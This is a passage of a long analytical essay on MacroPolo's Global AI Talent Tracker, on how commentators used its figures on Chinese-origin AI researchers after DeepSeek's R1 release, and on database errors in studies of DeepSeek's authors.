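# MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker in the debate over DeepSeek's talent

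## What the tracker measured and what its two editions found, 2020–2024

The Global AI Talent Tracker counts where leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers earned their first degrees and where they work now. MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago, launched it in 2020 and later released edition 2.0, dated 2023. The tracker became part of a larger debate in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that startled its American rivals and came from a largely China-educated team. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers have never held an affiliation outside China, and some commentators concluded that China no longer needs US training to produce leading AI researchers. Whether MacroPolo's percentages can support this conclusion depends on what MacroPolo counted.

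Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary, founded the Paulson Institute in 2011 to work on relations between the United States and China. MacroPolo studied China's economy, technology and politics for the institute until closing in 2025. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee built the tracker's first edition when Washington was debating limits on Chinese students. In the launch announcement, the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020), Sheehan warned that the American lead would vanish if the country began closing its doors. The accompanying analysis, MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), considered what would happen if every researcher of Chinese origin had to go home. The United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, and China would more than double its own. The analysis addressed what America gains from Chinese talent,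 rather than the question DeepSeek later raised of whether China could train such people alone.

### How MacroPolo counted

The tracker used papers accepted at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which many people in the industry regard as the top AI research conference. For the December 2019 conference, 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers, and reviewers accepted 21.6% of them. MacroPolo classed researchers with accepted papers as "top-tier" and described them as roughly the top 20% of the field. That figure is the acceptance rate, a share of submitted papers, so it doesn't account for people who never submit to NeurIPS.

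MacroPolo looked up only a sample of authors. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put the first edition's sample at 675 people. Accounts of how it was drawn differ slightly. According to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the edition, MacroPolo picked papers at random and took their authors; according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a newsletter article, it picked the authors themselves. The difference matters because co-authors often share a lab and a country, so a sample of 675 people drawn a whole paper at a time provides less information than one drawn person by person.

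The size of the second sample is less clear. The main page of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) gives the number of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022 (2,671, or 25.6% of submissions) but not the number of authors sampled. The Carnegie Endowment's successor study, *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covers more than 10,000 authors and describes the earlier random sample as much smaller. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a supplement to edition 2.0, warns that fewer than 35 people in the sample represent the whole Middle East.

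For each sampled author, MacroPolo recorded the undergraduate institution, graduate school and current workplace. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin, so "Chinese-origin" in the tracker means a person with a Chinese undergraduate degree, regardless of nationality. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), MacroPolo's pilot study of NeurIPS 2018, acknowledged that someone born in China who went to college in the United States would count as American unless the researchers could find a high school. This limitation matters little for the independence claim, since a person with an American bachelor's degree isn't a product of Chinese universities.

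MacroPolo also reported on a smaller elite group, which edition 2.0 labels the top 2%. On the Odd Lots podcast episode *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, MacroPolo's managing director, Damien Ma, said these were the authors whom the conference chose to give oral presentations, a group he put at about 2%. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists only 36 oral papers among 6,743 submissions, or about 0.5%, which is the label the first edition used. Comparisons of the elite across the two editions therefore compare a very small group with a wider one.

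MacroPolo's pilot study assigned every employer to the country of its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia counted as working for an American institution even though the job was in Beijing. The 2020 edition used headquarters for its chart of researchers at US institutions, but physical location for its chart of where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up. This is why two figures circulate for the same Chinese-origin researchers in 2019. 34% were located in China, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37% were at Chinese companies or universities.

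Slightly more people must have worked for Chinese institutions outside China than for foreign institutions inside it, the opposite of what the Microsoft example would suggest. Overseas labs of Chinese companies could explain the gap, as could Hong Kong, whose institutions MacroPolo had counted as Chinese in the pilot. The gap is three percentage points, which in this group is only five or six people.

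### The first edition: most Chinese-origin researchers were in America

China was already the largest source of top-tier researchers in the 2019 sample, in which 29% of authors had a first degree from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. But only 11% of authors worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 59% at US ones.

MacroPolo found that 56% of the Chinese-origin group were in the United States and 34% were in China. Of those who had completed graduate study in the United States, 88% had stayed to work there and 10% had gone back to China. The 88% is an average over recent graduates, people in mid-career and veterans, so it is a poor forecast of what someone finishing a PhD in 2019 would do.

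The percentages for Chinese-origin researchers come from a small sample. Sheehan and Zhuang, who later traced those at US institutions, counted exactly 100 of them in the sample. If those 100 made up 56% of the Chinese-origin group, the whole group was about 180 people. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 34% is roughly seven points either way, and clustering by paper would widen it. The 88% and 10% are based on even fewer people. The pilot study's equivalent of the 10% return rate was 21%, but that was three people out of 14, with a margin of 22 points, so the drop from 21% to 10% is not good evidence of a trend.

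The broad picture survives all of this. No plausible sampling error turns 34% into a majority.

### Edition 2.0: China's share grows, mostly at home

MacroPolo released the second edition in March 2024, based on authors from the December 2022 conference. The American figures in the table below come partly from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a syndicated New York Times report on the release. The 2019 figures for the elite group come from China Banking News, which took them from the first edition, and the 2022 figures come from MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024).

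| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| At US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Researchers at US institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| Researchers at US institutions with a first degree from the United States | 31% | 37% |
| Working outside the country of their first degree | 53% or 55% | 42% |
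| Elite group: first degree from China | 10% | 26% |
| Elite group: first degree from the United States | 35% | 28% |

The first edition put the share of authors working abroad at 53%, while edition 2.0 gives 42% and reports a fall of 13 points, which implies an earlier figure of 55%. The discrepancy is too small to matter. The elite rows are less reliable. Chinese-origin researchers already made up 29% of the ordinary top tier in 2019, so some of the rise in their elite share from 10% to 26% may come from widening the elite from 0.5% to 2%.

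Multiplying the shares in the table shows that Chinese-origin researchers (those with Chinese first degrees) at US institutions made up about 16% of all authors at the conference in both 2019 (27% of 59%) and 2022 (38% of 42%). Their share held steady while the overall American share fell, and their absolute number probably rose a good deal, since the conference had almost doubled in size. Nearly all of China's gain came from Chinese-origin researchers at Chinese institutions, who rose from about 11% of all authors to close to 28%.

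To explain the rapid change, Ruihan Huang, a lead author of edition 2.0, pointed MIT Technology Review to the roughly 2,000 AI majors that Chinese universities had set up and to a growing industry that could absorb the graduates. The industry's growth is the more convincing explanation. China's education ministry made AI a separate major in 2018, so the first four-year class graduated in the summer of 2022, a few months before the conference, and very few of those students can have been NeurIPS authors by then. When Odd Lots asked about the drop in mobility, Ma was more guarded, saying that the pandemic had distorted three years of data and that firm conclusions would have to wait for another edition.

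### The missing retention figure

The retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work in that country. It is the figure most relevant to arguments about Chinese talent, but it is hard to find in edition 2.0. MacroPolo wrote that more Chinese researchers were working in domestic industry but gave no number. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang said that the 2022 study did not give the percentage of Chinese-origin researchers who had stayed in China to study and work.

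None of the eight charts on the tracker's main page covers Chinese retention. Of the two closest, one shows how many researchers of all nationalities work abroad, and the other shows that most non-Americans with a US doctorate stay in the United States. But the supplement did include a chart of the proportion of each country's researchers who stay home, in the Asia-Pacific part of MacroPolo's regional breakdown. The text beside it names China and South Korea as the region's best at retaining talent but gives no figure for China.

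A reader in 2024 could also have worked out the maximum share of Chinese-origin authors who were at Chinese institutions in 2022. If 28% of all authors were at Chinese institutions and 47% were of Chinese origin, that share was at most 28/47, or 60%. The same calculation for 2019 gives 38%, just above the true 37%, because Chinese institutions employed hardly anyone from elsewhere. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) later put the 2022 share at 58%, up from about a third in 2019, and the Carnegie Endowment study, which slightly revises some other 2022 results, put it at 57%. A rise of more than 20 points is too large to be sampling noise, provided the second sample was roughly as large as the first.

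### Staying in China and training in China

The tracker counts researchers toward China's retention rate if they took their first degree in China and work there now, wherever they did their graduate study. Someone who takes a first degree in Beijing, does a PhD in Pittsburgh and returns to a job in Beijing therefore raises the rate as much as a classmate and colleague who did a doctorate in Beijing. The classmate's career supports the independence claim, but the first researcher's counts against it because it depended on an American university.

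The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a third classmate finishes a doctorate in Beijing and joins Google in California, the retention rate counts them as a loss, even though China trained them from start to finish. The rate alone therefore can't show how much China relies on American PhDs.

This seems not to have mattered much in 2019. In the 2018 pilot, nearly 60% of Chinese researchers had gone to graduate school in the United States. If that share held a year later and 10% of them returned, US-trained returnees made up about six of the 34 percentage points of Chinese retention. This is only a rough guess from two small samples, but it suggests that most Chinese-origin researchers working in China in 2019 had not done graduate study in the United States.

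The 2022 data suggest the same thing. MIT Technology Review reported from edition 2.0 that 90% of researchers who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work, and 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed in the United States. (The 80% covers all nationalities, so it can't be compared with the 88% for Chinese-origin researchers in 2019.) Ma called graduate school a key indicator of where people end up. If so, retention most likely rose because more people were doing their graduate study in China, which gives some support to the independence claim. This is an inference, though, and a retention rate of 57% or 58% doesn't establish it. Establishing it would require the share of Chinese-origin researchers in China with no foreign training, which MacroPolo could have calculated from its graduate school records but did not make a headline result in either edition.

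Even that figure would leave out what returnees pass on to their students. If a professor returns from Pittsburgh to teach in Beijing, the professor counts as one returnee, but all of the professor's doctoral students count as domestically trained. A record of degrees and employers can't show how much of the students' knowledge came through an American lab.

### Who the conference misses

In the pilot, MacroPolo called NeurIPS "necessarily incomplete" as a gauge of a country's talent and said that citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests should supplement it, but both editions of the tracker used NeurIPS alone. MacroPolo's earlier estimates also came with error margins, which later quotations rarely included. For example, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) puts the number of China-educated NeurIPS authors working in the United States at 1,712,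 plus or minus 23%.

The tracker's larger gap is in its coverage of engineers. Conferences accept papers for new ideas or results, but much of the work of building a large model is making known ideas run reliably on thousands of chips. *Global AI Talent Flows* notes that only two Chinese institutions, Tsinghua and Peking universities, appeared among the leading ones in the first edition, and doubts that they really held more top talent than China's big technology companies. Huawei joined the top 25 in 2022, which narrows the gap a little. DeepSeek's R1 was in large part an engineering achievement, and it came out more than two years after the papers in edition 2.0 were accepted, so the tracker can describe the pool from which DeepSeek hired but not the team itself.

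Differences in how readily researchers publish skew the figures in China's favor. The Economist pointed out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies that usually release their models openly may be more willing to publish. It also noted that America's best researchers increasingly work in labs that keep their results secret. When someone leaves a US university for one of those labs and stops publishing, the tracker no longer counts them, so the measured American share of top-tier researchers falls even though nobody has left the country.

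## How commentators cited the tracker after DeepSeek's release, 2025

In July 2024, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication Waves that his staff were mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that nobody on the team behind V2, a model released that May, had come back from overseas and that "they are all local." He acknowledged that the world's top 50 experts might not be in China, but thought that perhaps the company could train such people itself.

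Liang explained his hiring preference in remarks translated by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). He said that experienced people suit a company with short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run, and that China has plenty of candidates with those qualities. In the Waves interview, he indicated that Chinese AI was still behind, estimating that China's best labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result.

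Liang's remark became broader as journalists repeated it. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) quoted it on January 31 as a statement about V2. Ten days later, the New York Times reported Liang as saying that DeepSeek's core team had all attended university in China. This version covers more of the company, but it is a weaker claim about each person, since someone can attend university in China and then do a PhD in California.

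### The 47% as an explanation of DeepSeek

*What DeepSeek's success says about China's ability to nurture talent*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article, cited the tracker in reporting that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from Chinese undergraduate institutions, compared with about 18% from American ones. Damien Ma, whom the article calls MacroPolo's founder, said that China was turning out so many graduates that they had to go somewhere, and that those who didn't go abroad would start a company or join a Chinese one. He also acknowledged that the expansion of AI teaching had been uneven.

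The article wrongly says that the majority of "those top researchers" still work in the United States, which had been true in 2019. In edition 2.0, US institutions employed 42% of all top-tier researchers and, by the arithmetic in the previous section, only about a third of the Chinese-origin ones. They employed a majority only of the small elite group, at 57%. The error makes China look more dependent on America than the tracker's data suggest, so a reader arguing that China was independent could have made a better case from the tracker than from the article.

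In its conclusion, the article credited Chinese schools with producing a large pool of talent, but asked whether political control and a corporate culture focused on quick results would waste it.

Four days after the Times, the Chinese technology site TMTPost ran Chelsea Sun's *The Rise of DeepSeek Partially Tied to Chinese Talents’ New Career Choice* (2025). Sun cited MacroPolo's "nearly half" as evidence of a strong local talent base, but most of the article is about people returning to China. Its opening links DeepSeek's rise to hiring people who had studied in the United States, and its main example is Zizheng Pan, who finished an internship at the American chip designer Nvidia in 2023 and chose DeepSeek over staying in Silicon Valley. These hires are hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek hires only local people. The 47% figure is consistent with either account, so it does little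 to show whether DeepSeek's talent returned from abroad or never left.

On March 29 the Taipei Times ran a column by Shuli Ren of Bloomberg Opinion, who compared China's 47% with America's 18% and argued that DeepSeek should not have surprised anyone, because a bigger talent pool gives China a better chance to disrupt. The figure supports that modest claim. Ren also argued that observers shouldn't look only at the top 1%, because founders from less famous universities were producing breakthroughs too. The tracker can't be used to assess this second argument, since it would miss most of the engineers and founders Ren had in mind.

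Packer and Huang (2025), in *Can China’s universities power it to victory in the global AI race?*, cited MacroPolo as showing that China produced the most AI talent and was keeping more of it, but that the United States remained the top place for such people to work. Huang, a professor at Hiroshima University, added that many skilled Chinese researchers were moving to Europe and Singapore, so fewer departures for the United States need not mean that more researchers were staying in China.

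### The 38% and American dependence

Other writers cited a different finding from the same edition, that 38% of top-tier researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei built a report around this figure on February 6, 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China*, Nikkei called China a hidden supporter of American AI, presumed that many of these researchers had gone from a Chinese university to a US graduate school, and expected the United States to keep its lead for the time being. Ngo (2025) similarly wrote in *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* that the American lead would last as long as Chinese talent kept coming.

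Brookings had made this argument before DeepSeek's release. Its 2024 commentary, *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*, used edition 2.0 to press for easier visas and less suspicion of Chinese scientists. In April 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the case at more length. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* took nearly all its evidence from the tracker and concluded that the United States was "becoming more dependent" on Chinese researchers. ITIF wanted a special category of H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, for foreign AI researchers, and five years of federal money for university AI programs.

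ITIF based its conclusion on the rise in the share of researchers at US institutions with Chinese first degrees, from 27% in 2019 to 38% in 2022. But the share with American first degrees also rose, from 31% to 37%, so the foreign-educated share as a whole fell from 69% to 63%. In Asia Business Daily's breakdown, Europe's share fell from 11% to 6% and India's from 11% to 7%. American labs were drawing on fewer countries, which may be a good reason to worry about losing the Chinese researchers, but this is a narrower problem than a growing shortage of Americans.

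Representative André Carson told a House hearing that 38% of the top AI researchers in America were originally from China, and that the United States should welcome immigrants like them. Testimony to the Senate Energy Committee cited the 59% of top-tier researchers who worked in the United States, compared with the 20% who had American undergraduate degrees, as proof that the country attracts talent. The figures in the Senate testimony are the tracker's 2019 results. In edition 2.0, the share working in the United States is 42%, which makes the country look much less attractive to researchers.

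Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued for better immigration policy by citing an estimate that about 72% of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from outside the United States. The figure matches edition 2.0 of the tracker, in which 28% of the elite group had undergraduate degrees from American institutions. But it covers elite researchers worldwide, including people who have never lived in America, so it doesn't measure the share of America's researchers that a bad visa policy could drive away.

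The case for recruiting foreign talent did not depend on the tracker. In the week DeepSeek shook the markets, Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, "Let's steal their best engineers," the South China Morning Post reported. At a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek in April, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress urged Congress to have federal agencies identify promising foreign scientists. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) doesn't use MacroPolo's numbers.

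The 47% that made China look strong in Ren's column and the 38% that made America look dependent in Nikkei's report include some of the same people. The overlap is Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions, who were about 16% of all authors in 2022 and roughly one in three of those in the 47%. A writer who credits them to both China's talent base and America's workforce is counting them twice.

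### Jensen Huang's 50%

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used a similar number to argue against restrictions on chip exports. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling some of its AI chips to China without a license. Speaking in Taipei in May, Huang said that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and that Washington would not hold them back, according to Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* (2025). In TMTPost's *Half of Global AI Talent Is Chinese, U.S. Curbs Are a Mistake* (2025), he adds that the restrictions were undermining America's lead. Huang had a financial interest in the matter, since Nvidia stood to lose about $15 billion in sales.

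None of these reports gives a source for the 50%, and none connects it to MacroPolo. Its closeness to MacroPolo's 47% doesn't establish a connection, because other counts give similar results. In *China Goes “Democratic” on Artificial General Intelligence*, the blogger Mike Magee guessed that Huang had been using a report by Digital Science, a research data company. Magee describes the report as finding that over half of all AI researchers are based in China.

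The wording of Huang's claim changed later in the year. When he visited Beijing, Sarawak Tribune's *China home to 50% of world's AI researchers* reported him as saying that China was home to half the world's AI researchers. In October, Fortune's Jason Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, paraphrased him as saying that about half of them "are in China." The tracker could roughly support the May version if "Chinese" means people who went to college in China, but it can't support the later ones, because only 28% of top-tier researchers were at Chinese institutions in 2022.

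This difference matters for the argument about chips because export controls are meant to restrict what people in China can build, while a Tsinghua graduate at Google in California can use as many Nvidia chips as Google will buy. Huang therefore needs a figure for where these researchers work to support his case that America should want them building on its technology. Half may be right on a broad count like Digital Science's, but it isn't a finding about the authors MacroPolo studied.

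The meaning of the 38% figure changed in a similar way. López's *The U.S. Wants to Lead the AI Race at Any Cost* ran under a headline saying that 38% of America's AI experts "Are Trained in China." MacroPolo had established only that they earned their first degrees there. Many probably did most of their research training in the United States, which was the point of Nikkei's report.

### Who made the independence claim

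The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made the independence claim most plainly on February 9, 2025. Its column *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025) said of DeepSeek's mostly China-educated team that "cutting-edge innovation no longer relies on expatriate expertise or foreign-educated professionals." The column cites no figure from MacroPolo. It bases the claim on one company of fewer than 140 people, and adds that Silicon Valley still leads in capital, infrastructure and willingness to take risks.

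Others made similar but weaker claims. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, speaking only about DeepSeek, told Times Higher Education that the company's founders and core technical staff were almost entirely products of Chinese higher education. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, told the New York Times that he saw no big gap between Chinese and American education in AI, and that China's constraints lay elsewhere. In July the Hoover Institution described a "robust pipeline of homegrown talent" based on evidence about DeepSeek's own authors, though such a pipeline could still benefit from a foreign one.

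Commentators mostly didn't use the tracker to argue that China no longer needed foreign training. The writers and witnesses above who used MacroPolo's numbers said that China's talent pool was deep or that America depended on it, and the newspaper that declared foreign training unnecessary didn't use the numbers. This was still true in April 2026, when Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese researchers had made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS in 2022. Chan was arguing that Chinese labs innovate and don't merely copy American models, which could be true even if many of their staff trained in America.

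In February 2025 someone could read on one day that DeepSeek's engineers were homegrown and on the next that China produces nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. That reader could easily conclude that the second fact explained the first and that America no longer played a part.

### From 47% to independence

That conclusion fails for several reasons. First, the 47% includes people who trained as researchers in America and stayed there. Jing Li, an example from the Brookings commentary, studied physics at Peking University, took a PhD at MIT and worked on OpenAI's image and video models. A NeurIPS author with the same career would be part of the 47%. At least 40% of the Chinese-origin group worked outside Chinese institutions, so such careers were probably common.

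The retention rate leaves out people like Li but includes returnees, who can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, for example, did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before going back to China to found Moonshot AI, one of DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals, as KrASIA noted in an article first published by Nikkei Asia.

The conference sample doesn't describe DeepSeek's staff either. Some of the doctoral students Liang was hiring in 2024 could have had papers at NeurIPS in 2022, but the youngest graduates would have been undergraduates at the time. DeepSeek's team is also a poor guide to China as a whole, because Liang preferred to hire young local people. Its makeup doesn't show whether the country could do without returnees, and ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview contrasts DeepSeek with other Chinese labs that had "splurged on returnees."

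If a team with no American training built a model near the frontier, that single case would prove that American training isn't strictly necessary, which the percentages can't do. But Liang's "all local" referred to V2, not R1, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that about a quarter of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had held an American affiliation at some point. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a lab can build such a model with few US-trained people, but weaker evidence that it can do so with none.

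Having talent at home also doesn't mean that a country gains nothing from training abroad. Many Chinese students kept going to America after Chinese universities had improved. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* attributes this to things US universities offered, such as freedom of inquiry, strong peer review and closeness to leading research communities and technology companies. Students may also have gone for the salaries or the prestige, so their choices don't measure how much better the training was. The tracker doesn't measure this either, because that would require comparing researchers of similar ability who trained in the two countries, and MacroPolo only recorded where people had been.

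Fist's testimony describes a different kind of dependence, on American chips and published research. DeepSeek used Nvidia's processors and built on the Transformer, the model design that Google researchers published in 2017. This dependence is a serious objection to a claim of technological self-sufficiency but a weaker one to the independence claim, because anyone can read the Transformer paper without enrolling at an American university.

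The best reply in defense of independence is that people can keep studying abroad long after their country stops needing them to. If Chinese universities train enough good researchers, those who still go to the United States are a bonus, and counting returnees proves only that some people like studying abroad. The tracker supports this reply. If authors increased in line with papers, the number of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions must have grown nearly fivefold in three years. US-trained returnees were a small minority of that group in 2019, and they could account for the growth only if they had come back in enormous numbers. The trend has continued since. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees were in China in 2025, and that about three-fifths had continued their studies there.

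The reply is probably right, or becoming right, about the supply of ordinary top-tier researchers, but it is weaker for the very best. In 2022, 26% of the tracker's elite group had Chinese first degrees. ITIF puts the share of elite researchers working in China at under 8% in 2019 and the rise since then at four points, for a total of about 12% at most. So fewer than half of the elite researchers who took their first degrees in China were working there, compared with nearly 60% in the wider top tier. The elite sample is small and the figures are rough, but they count against the view that China could already do without America at the top of the field.

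A drop in the number of Chinese students going to America would not show that fewer want to go, because the United States has been making it harder for them to get in. The Times quoted Ma on graduates who don't go abroad, and also noted that Washington had tightened visas for Chinese students in fields including AI. The Quincy Institute argues that such restrictions push China to build up its own research system faster. If that is correct, some of the rise in home-trained researchers comes from students who wanted an American PhD but couldn't get a visa.

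## What the records of individual researchers showed, 2025–2026

MacroPolo looked at each researcher once, at the time of a conference. Finding out how many people at a Chinese lab had spent time in America, or how many Chinese researchers in America later went home, required following individuals over time. In 2025, one pair of researchers looked up everyone named on DeepSeek's main papers, and another pair traced 100 people from MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Their results seem to conflict, because most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience had returned to China, while most of the 100 had stayed in the United States.

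### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected 223 names from five DeepSeek papers, from the one on its first language model in January 2024 to the one on R1 a year later. They looked up the names in OpenAlex, a free database of academic papers and author profiles, and reconstructed careers from the institutions listed in the profiles. The Hoover Institution published the study in collaboration with Stanford HAI, so the Hoover and HAI figures on DeepSeek's staff come from the same dataset.

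OpenAlex had affiliations for 201 of the authors. Of these, 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had held a US affiliation at some point. The other 41 had been affiliated with institutions elsewhere abroad, such as in Britain, Australia or Singapore. Zegart and Johnston emphasized the 55%, but the 76% with no recorded US affiliation is a better figure for the independence claim, which is about American training.

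Of the 49 people with American ties, 31 had spent one year in the United States, nine had spent two to four years, and nine five or more. OpenAlex takes affiliations from the addresses on papers, so "one year" probably means that a US address appeared on someone's papers in a single year. This would be true of a visiting student, an intern, or a master's student who published once. An American PhD usually takes about five years, and only nine people had a record that long, though a doctoral student who published little would have a shorter one.

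In June 2026 the Hoover Institution released an update by the same authors, which added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |
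| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| "Key Team" members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

The Key Team is Zegart and Johnston's name for the 31 people who signed every paper. (In 2025, three of them had no known affiliations.)

In the update, Zegart and Johnston called one of America's problems "independence," meaning that China now produces many frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. This comes close to the independence claim and, unlike the Global Times column, is supported by data. But a domestic training pipeline could still depend on a few people with foreign training.

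### Headcounts and citations

The same data seem to support that objection. In the 2025 study, authors with a US affiliation had about twice as many citations as the average author. Multiplying the averages by headcount suggests that this quarter of the team held nearly half of its citations, and that everyone else averaged only about 700 each. Both "most of the team never left China" and "the most cited people often did" are therefore accurate summaries of the dataset. They differ because the second gives more weight to people with long publication records instead of counting every author equally.

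Ten of the Key Team's 31 members (32%) had purely Chinese records in 2026, compared with 54% of all authors with known affiliations. This difference does not by itself show that people with American training form the core of DeepSeek.

The evidence for that is weak, though. "Foreign" here means any country, and in 2025 only eight Key Team members had a US affiliation. Membership also depends heavily on length of service, because nobody who joined in 2025 could have signed a paper from early 2024. One of the 31 worked partly as a data annotator.

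Citations are a poor measure of what someone contributed to R1. They accumulate over a researcher's career, and older researchers have also had more time to go abroad. By 2026 the counts also included citations to DeepSeek's own work, and Zegart and Johnston attributed part of the rise in the median to how quickly the field took up the company's 2025 papers. Everyone listed on a paper is credited with its citations, whether they designed the training method or labeled data.

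A more basic problem is that one kind of database error could produce both the American ties and the high citation counts.

### Namesakes in the database

Zegart and Johnston's appendix lists the US institutions where DeepSeek's authors had supposedly worked or studied. The list is strange for a company that builds language models. It omits MIT but includes seven hospitals or medical systems, among them Boston Children's Hospital and the MD Anderson Cancer Center, and three drug companies, Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka. It also includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers.

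The 49 people had ties to 65 American institutions in 26 states, and no institution had ties to more than three of them. Zegart and Johnston took this spread as a sign that DeepSeek's researchers had engaged with a wide cross-section of American research. But the spread would look much the same if the database had confused DeepSeek's engineers with doctors and chemists of the same name.

Several individual records look wrong too. Zegart and Johnston put Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the people who had moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025) reports that he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University. The Hoover study lists eight years at UCLA and Optica for Zhenda Xie, another member of the Key Team. Allen found that Xie had studied entirely in China and had been an intern at Microsoft Research Asia. Optica is a professional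 society for optics, so the eight years probably belong to a physicist.

Other records conflict with how Zegart and Johnston chose their sample. They classed Bingxuan Wang and Peiyi Wang as having moved to the United States and stayed, even though both signed all five papers from a company in China. They also described four authors as apparently never having studied, trained or worked in China. These people may have contributed from abroad or moved away soon afterwards, but mistaken identity is at least as likely.

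OpenAlex uses a program to guess which papers belong to the same person. According to its help page, *Disambiguation*, the program compares names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citation patterns and, where they exist, ORCID numbers. It can mistakenly split one person's papers among several profiles or merge several people into one.

Chinese names make merging more likely, because different names in Chinese characters often look identical in the Roman alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes a matching method that made no false matches on a set of names in characters, but nearly 5% of its matches were false on a set in pinyin, the standard romanization. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports an extreme case in OpenAlex, where the profile for "Xiaohong Chen" contains 19,030 publications, too many for one person to have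 written.

It is harder to say how common such errors are. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) compared OpenAlex with checked publication lists for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They judged its precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to the person, to be "not high" in any of the three regions. OpenAlex split the work of 87 Chinese scholars across more than one profile, compared with 54 Americans.

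*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) checked 100 OpenAlex authors by hand and found that 96% of the profiles contained only the person's own papers. The sample came from people who had published at NeurIPS or a similar conference between 2003 and 2012, when there were fewer Chinese authors to confuse with one another. Matching papers to the right people is much harder for a team of mostly young Chinese engineers.

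OpenAlex has been trying to fix the problem. According to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), it split about 3.2 million wrongly merged profiles in the first quarter of 2026. It had planned to finish a complete rewrite of its matching system by then but didn't, and some profiles still combined people with entirely different names. In May, a month before Hoover's update came out, Augustyn (2026) wrote on an OpenAlex user forum, in *Significant errors in author information*, that a researcher who had published on metal alloys seemed to share a profile with a biomedical researcher.

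The Key Team shows how much the records can shift. Anyone who signed all seven papers must also have signed the first five, so a team of 31 in both years should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of them had purely Chinese records, but a year later only ten did. Four of them may have taken up posts abroad while still writing papers for DeepSeek, but a change in the database is more likely. Some of the new entries may still reflect genuine stays abroad, because OpenAlex also restored missing institutions to about 20 million papers in early 2026.

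Zegart and Johnston's 2025 paper doesn't discuss namesakes, though its notes cover authors who had no profile and differences between versions of the R1 author list. Their figures also vary between publications, which matters much less than the namesakes. The paper puts the share of authors with any Chinese affiliation at 98%, matching its count of 197 out of 201, while their *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) puts it at 89%.

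### Which way the errors point

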